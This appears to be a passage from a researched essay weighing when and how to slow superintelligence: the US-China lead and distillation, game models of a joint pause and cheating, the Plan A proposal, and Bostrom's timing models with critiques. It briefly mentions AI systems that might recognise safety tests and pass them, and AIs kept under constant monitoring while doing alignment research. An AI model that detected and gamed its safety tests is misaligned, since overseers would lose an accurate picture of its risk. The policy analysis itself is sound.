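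Chinese AI companies would probably be further behind if they couldn't learn from American ones. IFP estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones, which, based on past trends, should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk therefore estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work.

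The larger figure is much less certain, because nobody has observed Chinese AI developing in isolation. IFP had little evidence about the effect of distillation, and estimates of how much time a compute advantage is worth also differ. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, whereas IFP's figures imply about 11 months.

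ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to reduce wind resistance. They can distil American models, adopt methods that American companies have already tested, and buy training data for much less a few months after it first goes on sale. They can also steal secrets or hear about promising ideas. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy and slow down too.

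Suppose copying American models saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies keep each new model private for an extra six months. Chinese companies then lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the real gap may hardly change. A limit on American compute would shrink the lead more, though ChinaTalk expects some of the lead to remain. Each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a large cut in compute delays progress relatively little. By IFP's conversion, American companies that gave up half their compute would lose only about three months of their 13-month lead.

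This argument is weakest for AI that writes software, the kind that matters most for automating AI research. American companies have begun to hide their models' reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. But customers can still see the code a model writes and the tools it uses, and Chinese companies can check that code by running it. In ChinaTalk's view, China has copied most in coding and is closest to the United States there.

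New American restrictions may also widen the gap. According to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, IFP estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips a further fifth. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits remote access through overseas data centres. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with the Chinese company Moonshot, who said that losing all such access could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Chips from China's Huawei may fill part of the shortage by 2027.

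### How long a leader can wait

Gan divides a follower's progress into its own research and what it copies:

follower's speed = a + δ × G

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the capability gap, and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks, so there is less left to copy and the follower slows down. When a is constant, the follower catches up after

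catch-up time = ln(1 + δ × G / a) / δ

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimates that the follower is six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. His full model, in which research also speeds up, fits both estimates only if 81 percent of the follower's progress initially comes from copying. That percentage is therefore no more reliable than the 12-month estimate.

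A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it progresses at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. In Gan's example, keeping that pace takes less than 1 percent of the leader's compute. But the lead shrinks almost to nothing, which leaves the leader no time to react if the follower speeds up.

Keeping the lead doesn't by itself make the world safer, because the follower can also cause a catastrophe. Gan calculates the probability of catastrophe in either country, assuming that the follower develops AI at full speed and learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

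| Leader's policy | If the first country to finish ends the danger | If both countries must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with the freed compute going to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Compute floors: 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 97% | 99% |
| Only older AI for capability research | 87% | 97% |

The ceiling and the restriction to older AI reduce risk when the leader has no foreign rival, but increase it in this scenario, where the leader has one. Both slow the leader most near the end of takeoff, so the follower gets close when AI is most dangerous. Under the ceiling, the follower accounts for 47 points of the 97 percent risk, compared with 13 points of the 80 percent risk at full speed. Compute floors spread the delay more evenly across takeoff.

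Most of the benefit of waiting depends on whether the country that finishes first can protect everyone from the other's AI, perhaps by forcing it to stop. If it can't, the chance of catastrophe is 94 percent even when the leader is careful and pauses for 12 months. That chance falls to 62 percent if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader, and to 47 percent if the follower's own research stays slower but it adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. Sharing safety research with a rival could therefore matter as much as staying ahead.

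### Agreements that run out of time

Two countries that pause together can wait longer than one that pauses alone. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 12-month joint pause reduces the probability of catastrophe to 27 percent, and a 24-month joint pause to 7 percent. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger. If it doesn't, the probability after a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

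Each country would still be tempted to cheat. If the follower secretly resumed its research, the leader would have to discover this and restart before the follower caught up. As chips accumulate, the time needed to catch up shrinks from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. The gap in capability stays the same, so a government that watched only the gap would not notice that it had less time to respond.

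Gan uses a simple game to work out when this ends the agreement. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. If the other country does respond in time, the cheat gets only 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 percent:

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 0.32

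As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors need to look harder to keep the same chance of finding a cheat in time. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement, so neither will spend more than that on inspections. With Gan's assumed costs, inspections cost more than 1.5 once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9 of the pause. The table shows how other assumptions change that date.

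| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months instead of every 6 | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Cooperation never starts |
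| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The last two rows support the worry about more competitors. A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader, so there is less time to respond. At the start of a pause, a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

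Gan invented the payoffs and the cost of inspections, so month 18.9 isn't a forecast. He also assumes that overtaking the leader temporarily is valuable in itself. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause gets ahead but still loses the race, because the leader resumes on schedule and reaches the end of takeoff first. A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but 68 percent of attempts would still go undetected.

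Governments would also have to believe that each would restart development if the other cheated. If they thought a race was as dangerous as Gan's simulation suggests, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would do better to keep waiting than to race, and the follower would know this. The threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Cooperation then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

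### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a detailed proposal for an agreement of this kind, called Plan A. The proposal is written as a story about what governments should do and isn't meant as a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040.

Under Plan A, the two countries make the deal in 2029. Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, describes its terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The plan's creators estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Companies must publish their research, but can still train and sell models below a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate.

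In 2035, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, the countries stop raising the limit on AI capability. They put huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment in secure data centres, where other AIs and people monitor them constantly. In the story, the research succeeds by 2040. Governments then give aligned AIs control over critical matters such as nuclear weapons, and development of superintelligence resumes. Alexander writes that people should give the AIs until 2100 if they need that long to be sure it is safe.

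The main reason the plan does not delay longer before that point is that the deal might collapse. A country could also use hidden chips to build dangerous AI, though the plan's creators estimate that this would take more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, small laboratories might eventually be able to build dangerous AI without anyone noticing. In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, someone who appears to speak for the plan's creators gives a 10 percent chance that a secret project would match top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50 percent chance that the deal would break down or become much weaker by then.

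With odds like that, the consequences of a collapse matter a great deal. Plan A restricts algorithms from about 2030 but lets computing power grow. According to Forethought, total compute would increase about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Most of these chips would run AI workers, but a country that broke the deal could switch them to AI research. The plan's creators estimate that each tenfold increase in compute would make an uncontrolled takeoff about five times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted a year without the added compute could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

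Plan A would also create an algorithmic overhang, because companies could invent and publish new methods but an international consortium would ban the ones it considered too dangerous. Forethought also expects more companies and countries to acquire enough chips and knowledge for a rapid takeoff during the 2030s, so the delay would increase the number of potential competitors and how fast any of them could move.

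Plan A proposes that the United States and China each keep their chips where the other could destroy them. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country. Chip factories and robots would have to be just as vulnerable, or a country that cheated could quickly rebuild.

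Forethought doubts that this would work. Inspectors might need several days to discover a violation, by which time takeoff could be over. The country that cheated might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to defend its data centres. Above all, the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks might here deter the other country from punishing the violation, because it would lose its own data centres in return and with them much of its economy.

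China would have another reason to hold back. Under Plan A it would have more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but if the two destroyed each other's data centres, they would be left with their reserves, and China's would be only a tenth the size of America's. A third power would complicate matters further, because if Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy those.

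In Gan's example, cooperation fails at month 18.9, once compute has grown about ninefold. That month is not a deadline for Plan A, which is meant to pause for five years. Forethought quotes a forecast that compute under Plan A would grow by 26 to 100 percent a year after 2034, at which rate a ninefold increase would take three to ten years. But public research would leave China with methods as good as America's, and in Gan's model, countries that are more alike have less time to respond. The stock of chips is a bigger problem, because a country in the example needs about seven months to respond to a violation, whereas Forethought expects it to have days at most.

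Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments ban new chips and chip factories and let algorithms improve slowly. This would leave much less hardware for anyone to misuse. But large models that reason in readable text are probably easier to monitor than smaller models that use more efficient, unreadable reasoning, and new algorithms could leak to secret projects. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer. It would start by limiting hardware because governments could easily allow more chips later but would struggle to destroy chips that people had come to depend on.

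Any version of a joint slowdown needs China's consent. Astral Codex Ten suggests that China might agree because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes critics who doubt that China would accept a deal that kept it behind or that the United States would accept one that didn't. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the state-run Global Times reports that Chinese experts have described American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. It also notes that Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower copies would let the leader pause alone for 15 months instead of 12, and would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 29 to 18 percent if the leader used the extra time. But measures to slow copying, such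 as those Amodei wants, could make China less willing to join a pause.

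## What waiting costs in other dangers and in lives

Even if delaying superintelligence makes it safer, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end civilisation in the meantime. About 170,000 people also die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent some of these disasters and deaths. Delay is worthwhile only if it reduces AI risk by enough to make up for these losses.

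### AI risk and other existential risks

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Total existential risk is the cumulative probability of such a catastrophe from any cause, including AI. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) asks whether a delay that lowers AI risk would also lower the total.

McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. Based on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, he puts the combined risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage at about 0.003 percentage points a year, roughly 300 times less than a year of research would remove. McAleese thinks that if these were the only other dangers, people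 could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without adding much risk.

New technologies are a bigger worry. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers, some of them unforeseen, total about 8 percent this century, close to his 10 percent for AI. McAleese concludes that hurrying might reduce total risk if these dangers are greater than AI risk or growing. But the choice to wait another year depends on the risk that year adds. Spread evenly, 8 percent a century is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, still far below one point.

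A year's delay reduces total existential risk if

a > b × (1 − p)

- a is the AI risk that the delay removes.
- b is the risk per year from other dangers that a safe superintelligence would have prevented.
- p is the probability that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe if someone built it now.

The last term is there because only a safe superintelligence would protect anyone. The table shows the break-even point when p is 50 percent, on the generous assumption that a safe superintelligence would prevent every other catastrophe.

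| Other dangers | Risk per year (points) | Fall in AI risk per year needed to break even (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| The same, plus new technologies | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Ten times as much | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Level at which McAleese's one point a year only breaks even | 2 | 1 |

On McAleese's assumptions, delay reduces total risk unless the risk from other dangers reaches 2 percentage points a year, or about 87 percent a century. He is guessing that research lowers the risk from superintelligence by one point a year, but delay would still reduce total risk if research achieved only a tenth as much. If research achieved nothing, any delay would increase total risk.

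The danger from new technologies won't be spread evenly over time, though. Suppose that in 2040 people learn to engineer a pandemic with a 1 in 30 chance of ending civilisation, and that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2039. Delaying superintelligence until just after the pandemic danger adds about 1.7 percentage points of risk (half of 3.3). A one-year delay removes only one point of AI risk, so it raises the total. A two-year delay lowers the total slightly, and a five-year delay lowers it much more. McAleese would also slow the other dangerous technologies, so that people could delay superintelligence without facing those dangers first.

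The break-even rule also implies a time to stop waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises a 2021 model by Binder in which the best moment to launch comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the yearly risk from other dangers. This is the same rule with both sides divided by 1 − p:

keep waiting while a / (1 − p) > b

Suppose AI risk starts at 50 percent and a tenth of what remains disappears each year. The first year of waiting removes five percentage points, and each later year removes less than the one before. If other dangers add 0.09 points of risk a year, waiting stops reducing the total risk after about 39 years, when AI risk is down to 0.8 percent.

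### The lives of people already here

Bostrom arrives at much shorter delays because he counts deaths from ordinary causes during the wait. He takes a person-affecting standpoint, which here means considering only the interests of people who already exist. In any given year, they are much more likely to die of ordinary causes than in the collapse of civilisation. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. A better surgeon may turn up later, but the patient could die while waiting.

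His simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. People have an average of 40 years left to live. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years of life to only 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

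The 97 percent limit is so high partly because the model rules out waiting for AI to become safer. Bostrom's next model lets people choose when to launch, while safety research steadily reduces the risk. Average life expectancy is highest if they launch when

AI risk = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.
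- r is the rate at which safety research reduces AI risk. It is about 0.105 if a tenth of the risk disappears each year.

With these numbers, people should launch superintelligence when AI risk falls to 18.6 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, that takes 9.4 years. The table gives other results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of AI risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
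|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | Never |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The longest waits come when AI is very dangerous and safety research is slow but still useful. If research is fast, most of the safety work is soon done. If research achieves nothing, waiting only leads to more deaths, unless the risk is so high that launching is never worthwhile.

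Bostrom also tries other ways of valuing a long life. In the 9.4-year case, discounting future years by 3 percent a year extends the wait to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. If people also value each extra year less the more years they already have, the wait rises to 8.4 years.

The death rate matters more than any of these adjustments. Bostrom assumes a constant rate of 2.5 percent a year, which gives the right average of 40 remaining years but has too many people dying early. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. With that rate, his formula gives a wait of about 20 years instead of 9.4. The true figure is somewhat lower, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but Bostrom's simplification clearly biases the result towards haste.

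An average also hides differences between people. An old or seriously ill person may not survive a ten-year delay, whereas a healthy 20-year-old probably will. Bostrom argues that sick or poor people have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch, so a government that prioritized the worst off would choose a shorter delay.

### Moving quickly, then pausing briefly

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time it takes to develop AGI from any pause before its full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study AGI itself and use it in their work. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, and much slower progress after that.

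In Bostrom's model, the best pause after AGI arrives is often a few months or years. Developing AGI sooner can also be worthwhile, because the most productive safety research then starts while more of today's people are alive. In one case where AGI would normally take five years, people do best if it is launched after only 1.3 years.

Bostrom's argument is a version of the case for saving a slowdown for crunch time, but it leaves out the danger that accumulates for as long as a powerful AI exists. He places AI's danger almost entirely at the moment of launch, which would mean researchers could safely study a finished AGI for as long as they like. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that AI can do harm before anyone decides to deploy it.

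Bostrom considers that the world may become more dangerous as AGI approaches. Specialised AI might help more people make biological weapons, or countries might go to war over who gets AGI first. When he doubles the ordinary death rate during the pause, the best pause becomes only modestly shorter. But he treats this danger as extra individual deaths. If near-AGI systems could themselves end civilisation, a pause at that stage would be much riskier.

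He also models a pause whose length depends on safety tests. Researchers run a new test each time they reduce the risk by another 20 percent, and a system with a 30 percent risk fails the test 30 percent of the time. This pause does better than one of fixed length, because developers can launch early if tests go well and wait longer if they don't. But it depends on the system not recognising the tests.

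### What Bostrom's model leaves out

Bostrom's biggest omission, which he acknowledges, is future people. He had planned a second analysis that would include them, but set it aside and says it "might never get done". In 2003, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk, judged from an impersonal standpoint that includes future generations.

The difference is large even when everyone agrees about how dangerous AI is. The next table uses Bostrom's original death rate and an AI risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Total existential risk also includes 0.09 percentage points from other dangers for each year before launch.

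| Years of waiting | AI risk at launch | Total existential risk | Life expectancy of people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 700 years |
| 9.4 | 19% | 19% | 910 years |
| 20 | 6% | 8% | 813 years |
| 39 | 0.8% | 4% | 549 years |

Waiting 20 years instead of 9.4 reduces the life expectancy of people alive today by about 11 percent and more than halves total existential risk. Someone who cares mostly about living people, but also gives some weight to future generations, could easily prefer the longer wait. Bostrom's calculation treats a 19 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 19 percent of people, but the first is much worse for anyone who wants humanity to continue.

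In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom's conclusions favour rushing, but he can answer objections by saying he was only exploring one moral standpoint. Bostrom does write that his analysis alone implies no particular policy, but Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first.

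Häggström also doubts that the model describes what living people want. Many of them care about later generations, and he guesses that most would reject even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom considers love for particular people but thinks it has little overall effect, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren want to hurry for their grandparents'. This argument doesn't cover a wish for humanity to survive.

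Häggström also objects that Bostrom ignores consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. This is a strong objection to a company taking that gamble for everyone else. Its implications for how long to wait are less clear, since a majority could also choose a delay that a dying minority would reject.

Medical progress could justify a longer wait even if only living people count. If ordinary medicine cut the death rate by 90 percent, Bostrom's formula would extend the 9.4-year wait to about 32 years, because people could expect to live long enough to see a safer launch. He finds a much smaller effect when people discount the future by 3 percent a year, because they then prefer earlier benefits even if their risk of dying is low. Bostrom thinks such a medical breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is decades away, but he doesn't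 estimate how likely it is. Anyone who expects the breakthrough soon has less reason to accept the short delays he calculates.

### How a pause could backfire

All of these calculations assume that someone can choose the launch date. Governments and companies have only partial control over it, and Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could make matters worse.

If a pause in AI development comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause later. A pause also prolongs exposure to existing AI and to dangers that better AI could have reduced, and it can create an overhang. A temporary pause could become permanent, because whoever is in charge when the launch date arrives may always prefer to wait a little longer. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water.

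A pause could also drive AI development into secrecy or to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift the work to the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on destructive uses. Countries that had agreed to pause might cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.

Other problems are political. Badly designed rules could create paperwork without improving safety, and a recession could make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. Campaigners could become violent, lose credibility if nothing bad happened, or provoke the industry into sidelining safety researchers. Avoiding these risks of campaigning would mean giving up the campaign, even if the pause itself were a good idea.

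Bostrom says a pause could plausibly go wrong in many ways, but he doesn't estimate how likely each one is, so his list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. Some of these outcomes also couldn't happen together, since a pause can't both collapse early and last forever. He accepts that calls for a pause could help even if no pause follows, for example by attracting money to safety research.

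The risks also depend on who pauses. Bostrom most favours a leading company using some of its own lead for extra precautions. This needs no new government powers, and the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up, but leads are currently only months long. A government moratorium could last longer, but with a greater risk of bureaucracy, military control or a pause that never ends. An international ban would leave fewer places for dangerous work to continue, but if everyone enforced it well, there would also be nowhere left to develop AI after the ban was no longer needed.

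### Whether enforcement could be worse than the danger

A government would need a lot of power over computing to stop everyone from building superintelligence. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by someone who advises the US government on export controls for AI chips, warns that whoever held that power could use it to make their rule permanent. The adviser thinks this is especially likely while democracy is in retreat, and that the result could be worse than extinction because it might involve vast suffering. Belrose opposed an enforceable global pause for a similar reason.

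Supporters of strict controls often compare AI chips to uranium, which governments already control. The adviser replies that uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can monitor power stations without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses. The adviser spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses without invading people's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

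Suppose a strict system of control would cut AI risk from 20 to 10 percent, and that permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction. The system is worthwhile only if its own chance of leading to tyranny is below about 11 percent, since

0.9 × (1 − 0.11) ≈ 0.8

A milder measure that cut AI risk only to 18 percent would be worthwhile if its chance of leading to tyranny were below about 2.4 percent. Nobody has good estimates of these chances. The adviser believes strict control would probably add more risk than it removed, but offers no calculation.

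Superintelligence could also concentrate power. Forethought's warning about a single global dictator was about a country that won the race, so a world without controls isn't safe from tyranny either. A method of slowing down should be judged by how much it increases or reduces that danger.

The adviser accepts this and supports some milder measures, including certain export controls and rules requiring sellers of computing power to verify their customers' identities. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirmed that their biggest AI data centres were idle. This would not require monitoring what ordinary people did on their computers.

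Enforcement becomes more intrusive as a ban goes on. If algorithms kept improving, the 16-chip limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would eventually be too high, and inspectors would have to watch more people. Bostrom's extreme case is a pause that lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, at which point nobody could control it. Scher and colleagues would ban the research that leads to that point, but governments would then have to police what scientists study as well as what chips they own.

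## How much delay a slowdown in compute, algorithms or data produces

If developers had to stop increasing the compute used in training runs, better algorithms would still bring superintelligence closer, but more slowly. The length of the delay depends on how fast compute has grown and algorithms have improved, and on whether algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without more compute.

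### How fast compute is growing

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four- to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Most of the growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has risen about 50 percent a year.

This pace may not last. Part of the growth came from training runs getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and Epoch AI expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster.

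The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world's supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that once the top companies hold most of the chips, which could happen within a few years, their computing power can grow only as fast as total production. Memory may run short sooner. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will take 69 percent of the world's memory-chip capacity in 2027.

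### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is about 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a common scale, estimates about 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60, depending on how it averages the data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares these figures and gives 10 as a guess.

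| Estimate | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 2 to 37 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20 | 2 to 200 |

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Ho and colleagues studied only the pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023. Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Much recent progress has come from later stages, where developers train models to reason through problems. MIRI's figures cover 2023 to 2025 and include those later stages.

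MIRI also measures how quickly people can catch up to a capability that already exists. For each level of capability, it tracks how the least compute used to reach that level falls over time. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier, because followers can distil stronger models. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to distil.

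The catch-up rate is therefore of little use for predicting when superintelligence will arrive, but it matters a lot for how long a fixed ceiling on compute would work. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the limit in the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. If research continued and the compute needed to match Grok 4 fell by a factor of 3 each year, someone could build an equally good model within the limit after 5.7 years. It would take 2.2 years at a factor of 16 and 1.5 years at a factor of 60.

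All the estimates rest on limited data, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute, so extrapolating from those two models alone would imply progress of 5^12×, or about 240 million×, per year. In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two wasteful models had inflated the results. Without them, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× per year but the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. The statistical model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that every company has equally good software at any given time, so the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than its estimate.

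### The arithmetic of delay

If compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a deliberately cautious figure of about 10-fold, so 15-fold is not excessive.

Because growth multiplies, the time to reach a target is the logarithm of the required increase divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth. If compute grows by a factor c each year and algorithms by a factor a, stopping one of them multiplies the remaining time by

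stretch if compute stops growing = ln(c × a) / ln a

stretch if algorithms stop improving = ln(c × a) / ln c

With c = 5 and a = 3, stopping compute growth multiplies the remaining time by ln 15 / ln 3, or about 2.5. Stopping algorithmic progress multiplies it by ln 15 / ln 5, or about 1.7. The table applies these factors to a case where superintelligence would otherwise be four years away.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Stretch if compute stops | Stretch if algorithms stop | Four years becomes, if compute stops | Four years becomes, if algorithms stop |
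|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.5 | 1.7 | 9.9 years | 6.7 years |
| 6 times | 1.9 | 2.1 | 7.6 years | 8.5 years |
| 10 times | 1.7 | 2.4 | 6.8 years | 9.7 years |

A freeze on compute causes a longer delay than a freeze on algorithms if algorithms improve less than fivefold a year, and a shorter one if they improve faster. Some published estimates of that rate are above fivefold and others are below, so nobody can say with confidence which input would be better to limit.

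Temporary or partial slowdowns produce less delay. Suppose compute stops growing for three years, then resumes its old growth rate with no extra jump from chips accumulated during the pause. Algorithms keep improving meanwhile, so superintelligence arrives only 1.8 years late if they improve 3-fold a year, or 1.4 years late if they improve 6-fold. If the growth of training compute instead fell permanently to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which chip sales now grow, a four-year path to superintelligence would take about five and a half years with algorithms improving 3-fold a year.

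These figures assume that enough effective compute will produce superintelligence. They also assume that algorithms improve at the same rate however much compute is available, which is probably false.

### When less compute also slows algorithms

In the main model by Whitfill and colleagues, compute for experiments is the only input to better algorithms, so a permanent freeze on compute would eventually bring progress almost to a halt. Their appendix adds human researchers:

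growth of A = 0.95 × (0.33 × growth of experimental compute + 0.67 × growth of staff)

The growth rates are continuous, so fivefold growth a year is a rate of ln 5, or 1.61. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year, a rate of 0.47. In this version, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50.

The same equation gives a rough estimate of the delay if compute stops growing completely. With compute growing fivefold a year, algorithms contribute 0.80 a year and compute contributes 1.61, for a total of 2.41. If compute stops growing but OpenAI keeps hiring, the total falls to 0.30. The remaining time to a given target then becomes about eight times as long, compared with 2.5 times if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute. Algorithmic progress would take a while to slow down, so a nearby target would be delayed by less. The calculation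 also leaves out AI systems that do research, whose numbers could grow much faster than OpenAI's staff.

Whitfill and colleagues find that slower compute growth delays difficult milestones more than easy ones, because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. Under OpenAI's spending projections, AI that completes month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability would arrive seven years later than if the trend continued. The delays would be longer if compute has diminishing returns. With that assumption, AI that completes week-long tasks with 50 percent reliability would arrive seven years late instead of two.

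The evidence for this model is thin. Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to check that time horizons rise steadily with training compute when algorithms stay the same. They found a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, with some levelling off at the top, but they don't consider this result decisive.

How much delay a compute slowdown produces depends heavily on how large AI experiments have to be. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace research compute. In its baseline version, the two are strong substitutes, so more or better researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In another version, experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and labour can hardly replace compute. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence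 explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on whether experiments must be this large mixed. Researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and might get better at it. But someone who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has described many ideas that looked good at small scale and failed at large scale.

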